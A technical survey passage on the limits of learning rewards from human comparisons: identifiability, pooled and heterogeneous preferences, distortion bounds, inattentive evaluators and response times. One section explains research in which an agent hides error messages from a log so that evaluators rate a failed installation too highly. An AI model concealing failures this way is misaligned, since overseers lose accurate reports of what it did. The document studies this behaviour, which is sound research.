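By this measure, some errors do no harm. A program that assumes the wrong $\beta$ for a Boltzmann-rational person infers rewards on the wrong scale but ranks all policies correctly. In their longer paper on partial identifiability, Skalse and Abate show that a program that only needs the optimal policy can assume Boltzmann-rational behavior even if the person's choices follow some other pattern, provided the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. If someone takes the detour 60% of the time instead of the predicted 73%, the program underestimates the detour's advantage but still chooses it. The short-sighted walker in *Human irrationality*, who heads for the nearer but worse reward, does not meet this condition.

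Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor or dynamics differ at all from the person's own, the inferred reward can be as far from the true one as an unrelated reward. This is troubling because estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, and many studies suggest that people do not discount at the constant rate that standard models assume.

Another theorem covers small errors in the observed behavior. If a person chooses one of two actions 50.5% of the time but a program records 49.5%, the program infers the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model of behavior can exclude such reversals in general. This example is less alarming than the theorem, though, because someone so nearly indifferent between the actions has little at stake.

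These are all worst-case results. In the waypoint example, a small error in $\gamma$ mattered only because the potential was −100, which means a penalty of 90 for reaching the waypoint followed by a reward of 110 for leaving it. Few real goals look like this. The theorems show that the data do not rule out such rewards, but they do not show that a learning program would tend to choose them.

### Other environments, other questions and justified assumptions

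Watching people in several environments removes some of the ambiguity. One demonstration on the dry grid shows whether someone wants to go right or left, which no number of demonstrations on the slippery grid could show. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2016 result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh that optimal behavior under all possible dynamics resolves this kind of ambiguity. But even watching someone in every environment does not resolve the ambiguity between values and irrationality, because a person who likes coffee and always chooses the worse option behaves like a tea lover in all of them.

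Adding a different type of question can also help. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each can distinguish rewards that the other cannot. In the waypoint example, comparisons of whole routes do not separate the original reward from the shaped one. Asking an expert how much reward is still to come from the waypoint does, because the answer is 10 under the original reward and 0 under the shaped one. That question would not separate rewards X and Y on the slippery grid, but comparisons would. Within a single environment, most of the sources that Skalse and colleagues examined leave similar ambiguities, so adding a second source may not help.

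The remaining option is to restrict the set of possible rewards. Economists often fix the reward of one action in every state in advance, which Kang calls the anchor-action assumption. Suppose the robot can end the task by stopping in any state, and we know that stopping gives zero reward. Potential shaping would change the reward for stopping in state $s$ by $-\Phi(s)$, so $\Phi$ must be zero everywhere, and only the original reward remains. Limiting the size of rewards also helps. If the reward for every move is between −20 and 20, the potential at the waypoint must lie between −10 and about 22. An error of 0.01 in the discount factor then changes the value of the detour by at most about 0.2, which is too little to affect the choice.

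A restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it, and the comparisons often cannot show whether it does. A false restriction may do only modest damage. If stopping at the waypoint really lowers the reward by 2 but the program assumes that it has no effect, the program learns a reward with a potential of −2 there. The robot still behaves correctly at $\gamma = 0.9$, and at $\gamma = 0.5$ the program calculates the detour's value as 4.2 instead of 5.

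## Preferences pooled across people and questions

Choice rates can show how much better one option is than another, but only if every comparison reflects the same reward. Most datasets pool comparisons from many people, and a pooled choice rate mixes up how many people prefer an option with how strongly they prefer it.

Suppose a chatbot can answer a question in two ways. Sixty people gain 1 from answer A and nothing from B. Forty people gain 5 from B and nothing from A. In total, B is worth 200 and A is worth 60. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry fit gives it the higher reward. The data would look the same if the forty gained only 1 from B, but then A would be better, by 60 to 40. A million more comparisons would measure the 60% more precisely but would not show which of the two populations it came from.

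Noise in people's choices helps only sometimes. If each person follows the Bradley-Terry model, the sixty pick A 73% of the time and the forty almost never do. A then wins 44% of the comparisons, so the data correctly favor B. But if the sixty gained 2 from A, they would pick it 88% of the time and A would win 53% of the comparisons, even though B would still provide the larger total gain, 200 to 120. Choice rates can't exceed 100%, so a gain of 5 affects them only slightly more than a gain of 2. If each person answers once, the data can't distinguish this population from one in which everybody slightly prefers A.

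### Hidden context and Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input. It can be the group each person belongs to, the criterion an annotator applied, or information only the annotator had. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly benefits most users and badly hurts the few who need it.

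Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. They assume unlimited data in which people compare all pairs equally often. At the maximum-likelihood fit, each option's predicted wins match its actual wins:

$$\sum_b p(a \succ b) = \sum_b \sigma\big(\hat r(a) - \hat r(b)\big).$$

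The right-hand side is the same increasing function of $\hat r(a)$ for every option, so an option that wins more often gets a higher reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO also follows Borda count.

Under Borda count, the ranking of A and B can depend on what else people compare. If an answer C is added, and the sixty rank the answers A, B, C while the forty rank them B, C, A, then A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so B now comes first. The labels are the same whether the forty care five times as much as the sixty or everyone cares equally. Ranking B first is right in the first case but wrong in the second, because A then has the highest total, and a majority also prefers it to each of the others.

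The sixty could put A back in first place by pretending to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that pooled training gives annotators this incentive to misreport their preferences.

Pooling does no harm when disagreement resembles ordinary noise. Borda count ranks options by average reward if people's deviations from that average are independent and identically distributed across options and a mild further condition holds. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover that ranking from comparisons, even with unlimited data on every pair.

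### A range of rewards for each answer

One proposed remedy is a reward model that outputs a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. The predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is the chance that a random draw from A's distribution is higher than one from B's. A wide distribution is a sign that hidden context affects how people judge the answer. More data would not narrow it, because the width measures disagreement, not estimation error.

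Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged half of the pairs on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. The reward model's input did not include which criterion applied. The team used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer from a chatbot, and counted how often the reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

| Reward model | Training pairs | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
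|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical distribution | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical distribution, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The method detected the hidden criterion. In the version with normal distributions, the answers explained 89% of the variation in reward on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. The reward model became safer only with the cautious rule, which scores each answer by the lowest 1% of its distribution and so penalizes an answer that does badly on either criterion. That rule makes sense for jailbreaks, but it would not settle the choice between A and B, since each is worth nothing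 to a large share of people.

### What disagreement among people can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility pooling can lose. They define the distortion of a method as the highest possible ratio between the average utility of the best policy and that of the policy the method learns from unlimited comparisons. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person follows a Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities multiplied by $\beta$. If each person answers once, no method can guarantee a distortion below

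$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

This is 1.08 for $\beta=1$, 2.5 for $\beta=5$ and 5.0 for $\beta=10$.

Their proof uses a population like this one, with $\beta=5$. A fifth of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from all the others. Everyone else gets 0 from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. The special answer wins $0.2\times0.993+0.8\times0.378$, or about 50%, of its comparisons. Every other pair also splits evenly, because nobody prefers one ordinary answer to another. The comparisons are therefore no more informative than coin flips, and no method can find the special answer except by luck. Its average utility is 0.2, which is 2.5 times the 0.08 average for each of the others.

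A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats more than half the time. The proof rests on an inequality that holds for any two utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1:

$$\sigma\big(\beta(u-v)\big)-\tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\left(\tfrac{u}{4}-\ell v\right), \qquad \ell=\frac{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12}{\beta}.$$

Let $u$ be the utility of an answer from the Nash policy and $v$ that of an answer from the best policy. The Nash policy wins at least half of these comparisons on average, so the left-hand side averages at least zero. The average of $u$ is therefore at least $4\ell$ times the average of $v$, and $1/(4\ell)$ equals the bound above.

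Standard RLHF has a higher distortion. Without a KL limit, it is at most of order $\beta^2$, and for large $\beta$ it is at least about $\beta$. With a limit, it can grow exponentially in $\beta$. Gölz and colleagues show this with three answers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, where most comparisons involve $c$. Because a tiny minority loves $b$, $b$ beats $c$ slightly more often than $a$ does, although $a$ is far better for people on average. The fitted reward model therefore gives $b$ a higher reward than $a$. If the reference policy almost never gives $c$, the KL limit keeps the trained policy mostly to $a$ and $b$, and training picks $b$. These are worst cases, and typical losses could be much smaller.

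### Questions as voters

Pooling preferences across questions can lose information even if only one person judges. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give a short proof in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. Suppose one model answers the first question better, perhaps by avoiding a dangerous medical error, and another answers the second better because its spelling is cleaner. A judge who cares mostly about the first question would give the same labels as a judge who cares mostly about the second, so the labels aren't enough to determine which model is better overall.

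Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, treat questions as voters and a model's strategies as candidates to show how large the loss can be. They assume that training only teaches the model which of its $m$ existing strategies to use for each question. The model sorts questions into a limited number of internal types and must treat all questions of one type alike. A perfect labeler compares the strategies on every question without noise, including during training. Even with this feedback, for any training method there are utilities for which the result falls short of the best achievable by a factor of order $\sqrt m$.

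The proof is simplest for a model that cannot tell any questions apart. Suppose there are 100 strategies and the questions are divided into ten equal groups. Strategy 1 gives the best answer to questions in the first group, strategy 2 to those in the second, and so on. The remaining strategies rank below the best one in a fixed order. The training method receives only these rankings and produces some mix of strategies. At least one of the first ten strategies must get a probability of 10% or less.

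Suppose it is strategy 7. We can choose utilities that fit the rankings but make this a bad decision. On the seventh group, strategy 7 is worth 1 and every other strategy almost nothing. On all other questions, each strategy is worth about 0.01, with tiny differences that produce the right order. Always using strategy 7 averages a utility of $0.1\times1+0.9\times0.01=0.109$. The trained model averages at most $0.1\times0.1+0.9\times0.01=0.019$, less than a fifth as much. For $m$ strategies and $\sqrt m$ groups, the ratio of the first average to the second is about $\sqrt m/2$.

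Real models can tell many questions apart, so to cover these models Zhao and colleagues assign questions to groups at random. The number of questions has to be much larger than both the number of internal types and the logarithm of the number of ways the model could sort questions into types. Some assignment then spreads every group roughly evenly over the types, however the model sorts the questions. Training then can't separate the groups, so the simple argument still applies.

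The theorem depends on this assumption. If the model could recognize which group a question belongs to, it could use the winning strategy each time, and comparisons would be enough. The numerical condition is plausible because there are so many possible questions. The random grouping is less realistic, because it makes the best strategy for one question unrelated to the best strategy for a nearly identical one. A real model can usually recognize that a poem and a proof need different approaches. The theorem shows that every model has a bad case, but not that such cases are common.

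The problem is more realistic when a model can't predict which questions it will get wrong. Suppose a direct answer is worth 1 on nine questions out of ten and 0 on the tenth, where it contains a mistake. If the model takes longer and checks its work, its answer is worth 0.95 every time. Answering directly wins 90% of the comparisons, but its average value is 0.90, which is lower than the 0.95 from checking.

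Zhao and colleagues think this helps explain why RLHF did little for reasoning. For each of 50 questions, they picked two correct answers, one with self-correction and one without, and asked Gemini 2.0 Pro which was better. It usually chose the more direct answer. This supports only part of the explanation, because the judge was an AI model and both answers were always correct. The experiment did not test whether training on such labels makes a model worse at reasoning.

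Noise in people's choices could in principle reveal which questions matter more, but only if it has the right form. Suppose a person picks A over B with probability $u(A)/(u(A)+u(B))$. Multiplying all the utilities on one question by ten leaves the choice rates unchanged, so they provide no evidence about that question's importance. The table compares the worst cases with unlimited data.

| Who or what differs | Labels | Method | Worst-case loss factor |
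|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Noiseless | Any | At least of order √m |
| Questions | Depend on ratios of utilities | Any | At least of order m |
| People | Bradley-Terry, one per person | Nash learning (best possible) | About β/2 for large β |
| People | Bradley-Terry | RLHF without a KL limit | At most of order β² |
| People | Bradley-Terry | RLHF with a KL limit | Can grow exponentially in β |

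When people disagree, the best possible factor does not grow with the number of answers, because the Bradley-Terry noise in their choices contains some information about how much they care. As $\beta$ rises, choices become less noisy, so this information disappears and the factor grows without limit.

### Asking for numbers

The direct remedy is to ask people how much better one answer is than another. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that collecting numerical ratings in proportion to $\log^2 m$ reduces the loss to a constant factor. Rankings can therefore supply most of the data, with relatively few ratings to set the scale.

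Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. The labelers judged over 25,000 pairs and reported that naming a price took 6–10% longer than just choosing an answer. The team then adapted DPO to fit the differences in reward to these amounts.

In a small test, labelers chose which of two models they preferred overall when the models differed on only three prompts. Training on prices favored the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In a simulation with a gold reward, training on exact reward differences did better after 2,000 steps than ordinary DPO after more than 14,000. That comparison overstates the method's practical advantage, because people can't give such exact numbers.

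With human prices, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each case by its price, the new method scored 56.7% and the other 52.8%. The new method did worse on style, with 55.6% against 66.7%. Using prices therefore shifted the model's priorities toward what people had valued more, but did not make it better at predicting their choices overall.

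Prices are better for weighing questions against each other than for weighing people, because a rich person may offer more money than a poor person for an improvement that matters less to them. Whitfill and Slocum correct for differences between labelers by dividing each labeler's prices by their standard deviation. If A and B were the only answers anyone priced, this correction would erase the difference between the sixty and the forty. With many questions, it would preserve how much each person cares about one question relative to another, but still assume that everyone's feelings vary equally in strength.

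### Knowing who answered

Recording who gave each label makes it possible to study people separately. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, ask how often each person must compare the same pair before the average utilities can be ranked correctly. If someone picks A $W$ times out of $d$, one of their methods gives that person the score

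$$H_W - H_{d-W}, \qquad H_k = 1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k,$$

with $H_0=0$. The average score comes close to the average difference in utility, because its bias shrinks exponentially with $d$. Consider again the population in which the sixty gain 2 from A and the forty gain 5 from B. With unlimited people, the average score still favors A at nine comparisons per person, and favors B from ten onward.

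In general, Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats must grow as $\log(1/\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in average utility, and that this many is enough. Adding people can't replace the repeats. Existing data contain few repeats. For example, an early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three per user on average. The theory also assumes that each repeated choice is independent, but someone who sees the same pair ten times will probably remember their first answer, in which case the other nine add no information.

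Knowing which group a person belongs to can be enough. If a chatbot can identify the forty, it can give them B and everyone else A, for a total of 260, without learning how much anyone cares. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) develop this idea for groups that may overlap in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Their method achieves the bound of Gölz and colleagues within every group at once, using one comparison per person. The loss for a group can disappear as its members come to share a favorite answer.

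Brodkey and colleagues tested the new method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, from which they simulated one comparison per person. For the worst-served of six groups, average utility under the best fixed mix of coffees was 1.08 times what the method achieved. The ratio was 1.28 for Nash learning on the pooled data and 1.12 for handing out coffees at random, so pooled learning served its worst-off group less well than random assignment did. The team chose some groups because their preferences differed from the average, so arbitrary groups would probably benefit less.

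Knowing who gave each label can also make things worse if the program models the disagreement wrongly. The method in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) learns one shared reward and a trust value for each annotator, and reverses the labels of anyone whose trust value is negative. The true reward and trust values fit the labels exactly as well as their opposites do, so the method needs a majority of reliable annotators. In simulations that met this condition, it found the right direction about 99% of the time. If it were applied to the sixty and the forty, it would treat the forty as adversaries and count their labels as votes for A.

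*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) notes that an even split may mean that half of people prefer each answer, or that nobody has a preference and everyone had to pick one. Letting people answer "no preference" would help distinguish the two cases.

### Two anchor questions

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, add two questions about single responses instead of pairs. They ask whether a response reaches a lower quality threshold $\tau_1$ and whether it reaches a higher one $\tau_2$. Suppose its utility varies from person to person with a normal distribution of mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the shares of people who answer yes, and let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the corresponding points on the standard normal curve, so that $q_k=\Phi(z_k)$. Then

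$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1.$$

For example, the thresholds might be 0 and 2. If 69% of people say that a response reaches the first threshold and 31% say it reaches the second, $z_1$ is 0.5 and $z_2$ is −0.5, so the response has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If the shares for another response are 84% and 16%, it has the same mean but a standard deviation of 1. People comparing the two responses would split evenly, which would not show that the first is more divisive.

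The anchors also fix the zero point and the scale, which comparisons leave open, although neither affects the ranking. The larger risk is that the normal model is wrong. It implies that the answer with the higher mean wins most comparisons, which is false for the sixty and the forty. Anchor questions would help even there. With thresholds at 0.5 and 3, 60% of people would place A above the lower threshold and none would place it above the higher one, while 40% would place B above both. This would show that the people who like B like it more than the others like A. But it requires everyone to understand the thresholds in the same way, and one person may call an answer "good" when another with the same opinion of it would say "excellent".

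In experiments with training data from the MultiPref dataset, the anchors raised a 3-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 73% to between 78% and 82%. The improvement shrank only a little when Fang and colleagues used half of the anchor labels. However, the labels came from an existing reward model or from AI judges, not from groups of people. The other reward models in the comparison had no access to these labels, which could explain much of the gain. A single judge's score also doesn't show how much people disagree. The experiments show that extra quality labels help, but they do not test whether asking real people two questions would recover the spread of their preferences.

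## Evaluators who miss the relevant difference

Asking people how much they like an answer helps only if they know what they are judging. Someone may be pleased with a program without knowing that it contains a security hole, either because they had no way to see the hole or because they had the code on screen and didn't notice it. In both cases, we learn little about the program's quality from their honest judgment, and asking again would probably produce the same judgment.

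### A hidden installation failure

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study evaluators who see only part of what an AI agent did. The evaluator sees an observation of each trajectory, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. The evaluator's choices then follow the Bradley-Terry model, but with the average return under that belief in place of the true return. Standard RLHF does not account for this belief, so even with unlimited comparisons it learns how good each trajectory looks to the evaluator rather than its true return.

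In the paper's main example, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The agent first installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for programming graphics cards. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also keep error messages out of the log. A hidden failure subtracts 6, because the user dislikes the concealment.

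After a hidden failure, the log shows only the driver, just as it would if the agent had stopped there. Suppose the evaluator considers both explanations equally likely. Stopping has a return of 1 and a hidden failure has a return of −5, so the evaluator expects an average return of −2 from this log. A visible failure has a return of −4. The evaluator therefore rates the hidden failure above the visible one, although its actual return is lower.

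The table compares the agent's three options after it has installed the driver. In the first case, installing CUDA works half the time, and the evaluator is 50% sure that a log showing only the driver conceals a failure. In the second case, the installation works 10% of the time, and the evaluator is 90% sure.

| Agent's policy | True return, first case | Apparent return, first case | True return, second case | Apparent return, second case |
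|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, RLHF favors hiding errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the policy leads the evaluator to overestimate it and so looks better than the best policy. RLHF would favor logging errors only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure of a hidden failure. More comparisons would not help, since evaluators who see the same log and hold the same beliefs would choose at the same rates.

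An evaluator's suspicion can also cause harm. In the second case, the agent should stop, but stopping looks to the evaluator like a hidden failure. RLHF therefore favors attempting an installation that usually fails, because the error messages at least show that the agent concealed nothing. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, which means accepting a real loss to keep the evaluator from underestimating the agent.

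They prove that when each state always produces the same observation, these are the only two ways to fail. Let $J$ be a policy's average true return, $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average apparent return, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ the average amounts by which the evaluator overestimates and underestimates its trajectories. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-.$$

If RLHF selects a suboptimal policy, that policy has a lower $J$ but a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the best one. It must therefore have a higher $E^+$, a lower $E^-$, or both. The same argument applies to DPO.

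An evaluator's judgments depend heavily on what they expect of the agent. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how often the agent hides failures would judge each policy correctly on average. For real evaluators, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a human study in which people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed their preferences, and simple interventions could change those beliefs.

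### What known beliefs leave open

A program given the evaluator's beliefs can treat each comparison as one between average returns. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated settings, including both cases in the table. The program found the best policy in three of them, while standard RLHF found it in none.

The agent still hid errors in the first case. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, and both versions have a return of 11. If the evaluator considers the two versions equally likely, a reward that gives 111 to the one with suppression and −89 to the one without also averages 11 across them. This reward predicts every comparison as well as the correct one does, but a policy trained on it would suppress errors.

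Lang and colleagues describe exactly which changes to the returns remain possible, apart from adding a constant. Let $\Gamma$ be the operation that adds up the rewards of single states into returns, and $B$ the operation that averages returns according to the evaluator's beliefs. The ambiguity is

$$\ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma.$$

A change belongs to $\ker B$ if it averages to zero for every observation, and to $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$ if some reward for single states could produce it. The second requirement sometimes removes all the ambiguity. In another of their examples, an agent installs Python and then perhaps NumPy, a library for numerical computing. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so the log looks as if the agent had stopped after Python. But three other logs, which are not ambiguous, reveal the return from stopping:

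$$G(\text{stop after Python}) = G(\text{fail after Python}) + G(\text{do nothing}) - G(\text{fail without Python}).$$

The evaluator's choices also reveal the average for the ambiguous log, so the program can calculate the return from a silent success. In this example, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

People rarely hold beliefs about entire sequences of states, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that people judge by features, such as whether code is valid or contains a vulnerability. They call a model of the evaluator's beliefs complete if every change in the reward that leaves the evaluator's judgments the same also leaves all true returns the same. With a complete model, the judgments leave no ambiguity about the true returns. If nothing is known about the reward in advance,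 completeness requires that the true feature list of every possible trajectory be a weighted sum of feature lists the evaluator believes in.

In one of their examples, an evaluator judges four pieces of code. Only the last contains a vulnerability, and the evaluator misses it. The evaluator therefore believes that none of them has a vulnerability, so the judgments fit both a reward that favors vulnerabilities and one that penalizes them. Adding a fifth piece, identical to the fourth except that the evaluator notices its vulnerability, makes the model complete.

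Suppose the evaluator gives a score of 1 to the code with the missed vulnerability and −4 to the code with the noticed one. If the program is given data on what the evaluator noticed, it calculates that a noticed vulnerability lowers the score by 5 and corrects the first score to −4. A program designed as if the evaluator notices everything has two different scores for code with identical features. If it fits their average, it gives both pieces −1.5, however many times the evaluator repeats the scores.

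The correction works only if someone knows which vulnerabilities the evaluator missed, and finding that out is most of the difficulty. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal representations of large AI models could help model what people believe, but they have not tested this.

### Equally good or hard to tell apart

Even when all the evidence is on screen, people may not take it in. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by setting the log-odds of choosing one answer over another to

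$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true difference in reward, the one the person would find after considering everything relevant. The attention $\beta$, which is never negative, measures how strongly that difference affects the choice. The default $\eta$ covers influences such as the order of the answers or their format. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case with no default and the same attention for every pair. Xing bases the formula on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of information against the effort of getting it.

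With no default, a 50–50 split can mean that the answers are equally good ($\Delta = 0$) or that people can't tell them apart ($\beta = 0$). Under the Bradley-Terry model, it always means the first. If attention is zero, the labels are coin flips and contain no information about the reward, even though statisticians often consider evenly split pairs the most informative.

Other choice rates are ambiguous too. If people choose an answer 73% of the time, the log-odds are 1, and all of these explanations fit:

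| True difference | Attention | Default |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.5 | 2 |

In the last row, people usually choose the worse answer. For any rewards and attention levels, setting the default for each pair to $\ell - \beta\Delta$ reproduces the choice rates exactly, so neither more labels nor a larger reward model can separate rewards, attention and defaults. If we assume there are no defaults, we can tell from the majority choice which answer is better, but not by how much.

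Differences in attention can reverse a learned ranking even when every majority is right. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The log-odds are $\varepsilon$ for A over B, $\varepsilon$ for A over C and $5\varepsilon$ for B over C, where $\varepsilon$ is small. This means that attention is $\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon/2$ and $5\varepsilon$ for the three pairs. If people compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit is close to a least-squares fit. With C's reward fixed at zero, it minimizes

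$$(r_A - r_B - \varepsilon)^2 + (r_A - \varepsilon)^2 + (r_B - 5\varepsilon)^2.$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives $2r_A - r_B = 2\varepsilon$ and $2r_B - r_A = 4\varepsilon$. The solution is $r_A = 8\varepsilon/3$ and $r_B = 10\varepsilon/3$, so the fit ranks B above A.

This is Borda count again. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, A wins 52.5% of its comparisons against B and 52.5% against C. B wins only 47.5% against A but 62.2% against C, for an average of 54.9%. B's average is higher because people notice its advantage over C much more easily than they notice A's larger advantage over C.

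As with other misspecified fits, the ranking depends on the mix of comparisons, not their number. The least-squares fit ranks A first once people compare A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, but the labels alone don't show that the mix should be changed this way.

### How many labels low attention costs

Suppose there is no default and we know that one answer is better by $\delta$, but not which one. People choose the better answer with a probability of about $\tfrac12 + \beta\delta/4$ when $\beta\delta$ is small. Xing shows that each label then provides at most $(\beta\delta)^2/2$ units of information, measured by KL divergence, for telling the two possibilities apart. It follows that any method with an error rate of at most $\alpha$ needs

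$$n \ge \frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{\beta^2\delta^2}$$

labels. For $\delta = 1$ and an error rate of 5%, this is at least 13 labels when attention is 0.5, 52 when it is 0.25, 324 when it is 0.1 and 32,400 when it is 0.01. Halving attention quadruples the number, and at zero attention no number is enough. Ten times as many labels make up for roughly a threefold drop in attention.

Evaluators' defaults, such as favoring a confident tone, make the problem worse. Suppose attention is 0.1, the true difference is 1, and the worse answer's confident tone adds 0.2 to its log-odds. Evaluators then prefer the better answer only 47.5% of the time, however many labels we collect.

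### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

We can't measure attention from labels alone, but we can use them to check whether the log-odds around a cycle of comparisons add up to zero, which they may not when attention varies. Under the Bradley-Terry model they always do, because each reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In the example with A, B and C, they add up to $\varepsilon + 5\varepsilon - \varepsilon = 5\varepsilon$, so no reward reproduces them exactly.

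Xing looked for such cycles in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes, excluding ties, that covered 74 pairs of language models with at least 100 votes per pair. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores could reproduce made up 4.2% of the total sum of squares. Random variation alone would produce 2.5% on average and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time. The excess looked largest for programming questions, which may take more attention to judge, but that result could be due to chance and was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side.

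The misfit is real but small, at about 0.001 bits per vote after correcting for noise, and Xing acknowledges that it could have several causes. One is that the votes pool many people and questions, which can produce cycles even if everyone is attentive and consistent. If three people rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions about how people's rankings vary, such cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that language models' choices contain inconsistencies that random noise around one ranking can't explain, and that several rankings predict those choices better.

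A larger study of Arena votes counts against a simple version of the attention explanation. If people often overlook differences between similar models, votes between them should be closer to even than the models' scores imply. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in 1.8 million votes. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Between versions of the same model, the log-odds of a win were 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted.

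Their explanation is that similar answers share most of the qualities that people happen to like or dislike, so these cancel out and the choice depends on the few details that differ. If the random influences on two similar answers have correlation $\rho$, and those on unrelated answers have none, votes between the similar answers are more decisive by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A factor of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47.

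This doesn't rule out attention as a cause of the cycles. Differences may be easier to spot between two answers with nearly the same wording, so attention may be higher for similar pairs. Voters also called ties more often between versions of the same model (44% of votes, compared with 35% for unrelated models). People who couldn't see a difference may have called a tie, so leaving out ties would leave mostly the votes of people who noticed a difference. When Bakshi and colleagues counted every tie, the factor for versions fell to 1.21.

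### What response times reveal

If labels can't separate reward from attention, a measurement of how people reached their choices might. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a standard model from psychology. Evidence builds up at a rate $r$, mixed with random noise, until it reaches a threshold $a$ in favor of one option. The choice probability and the average decision time are

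$$P = \sigma(2ar), \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a\tanh(ar)}{r}.$$

Sawarni and colleagues take $r$ to be the difference in reward. Decision times are especially useful for strong preferences, where choice rates are so close to 100% that it is hard to infer the preference's strength from them. For example, with $a = 1$, people decide twice as fast when $r = 6$ as when $r = 3$.

We can also use response times to tell a close call from a hasty one. Suppose one annotator has a threshold of 1 and sees a difference of 0.1, while another has a threshold of 0.1 and sees a difference of 1. Both choose the better answer 55% of the time, but the first takes about a hundred times as long. We can solve for the threshold and the difference using the choice rate and the average time.

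Real response times are harder to interpret because they also depend on how fast someone reads and how complex the text is. *ResponseRank* therefore compares times only within similar groups, such as choices by the same annotator. In simulations, it matched a standard Bradley-Terry fit while using 61–83% of the data. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that labels alone are not always enough for a model to adapt to a new kind of person, and that adding response times solves this if decisions follow the psychological model.

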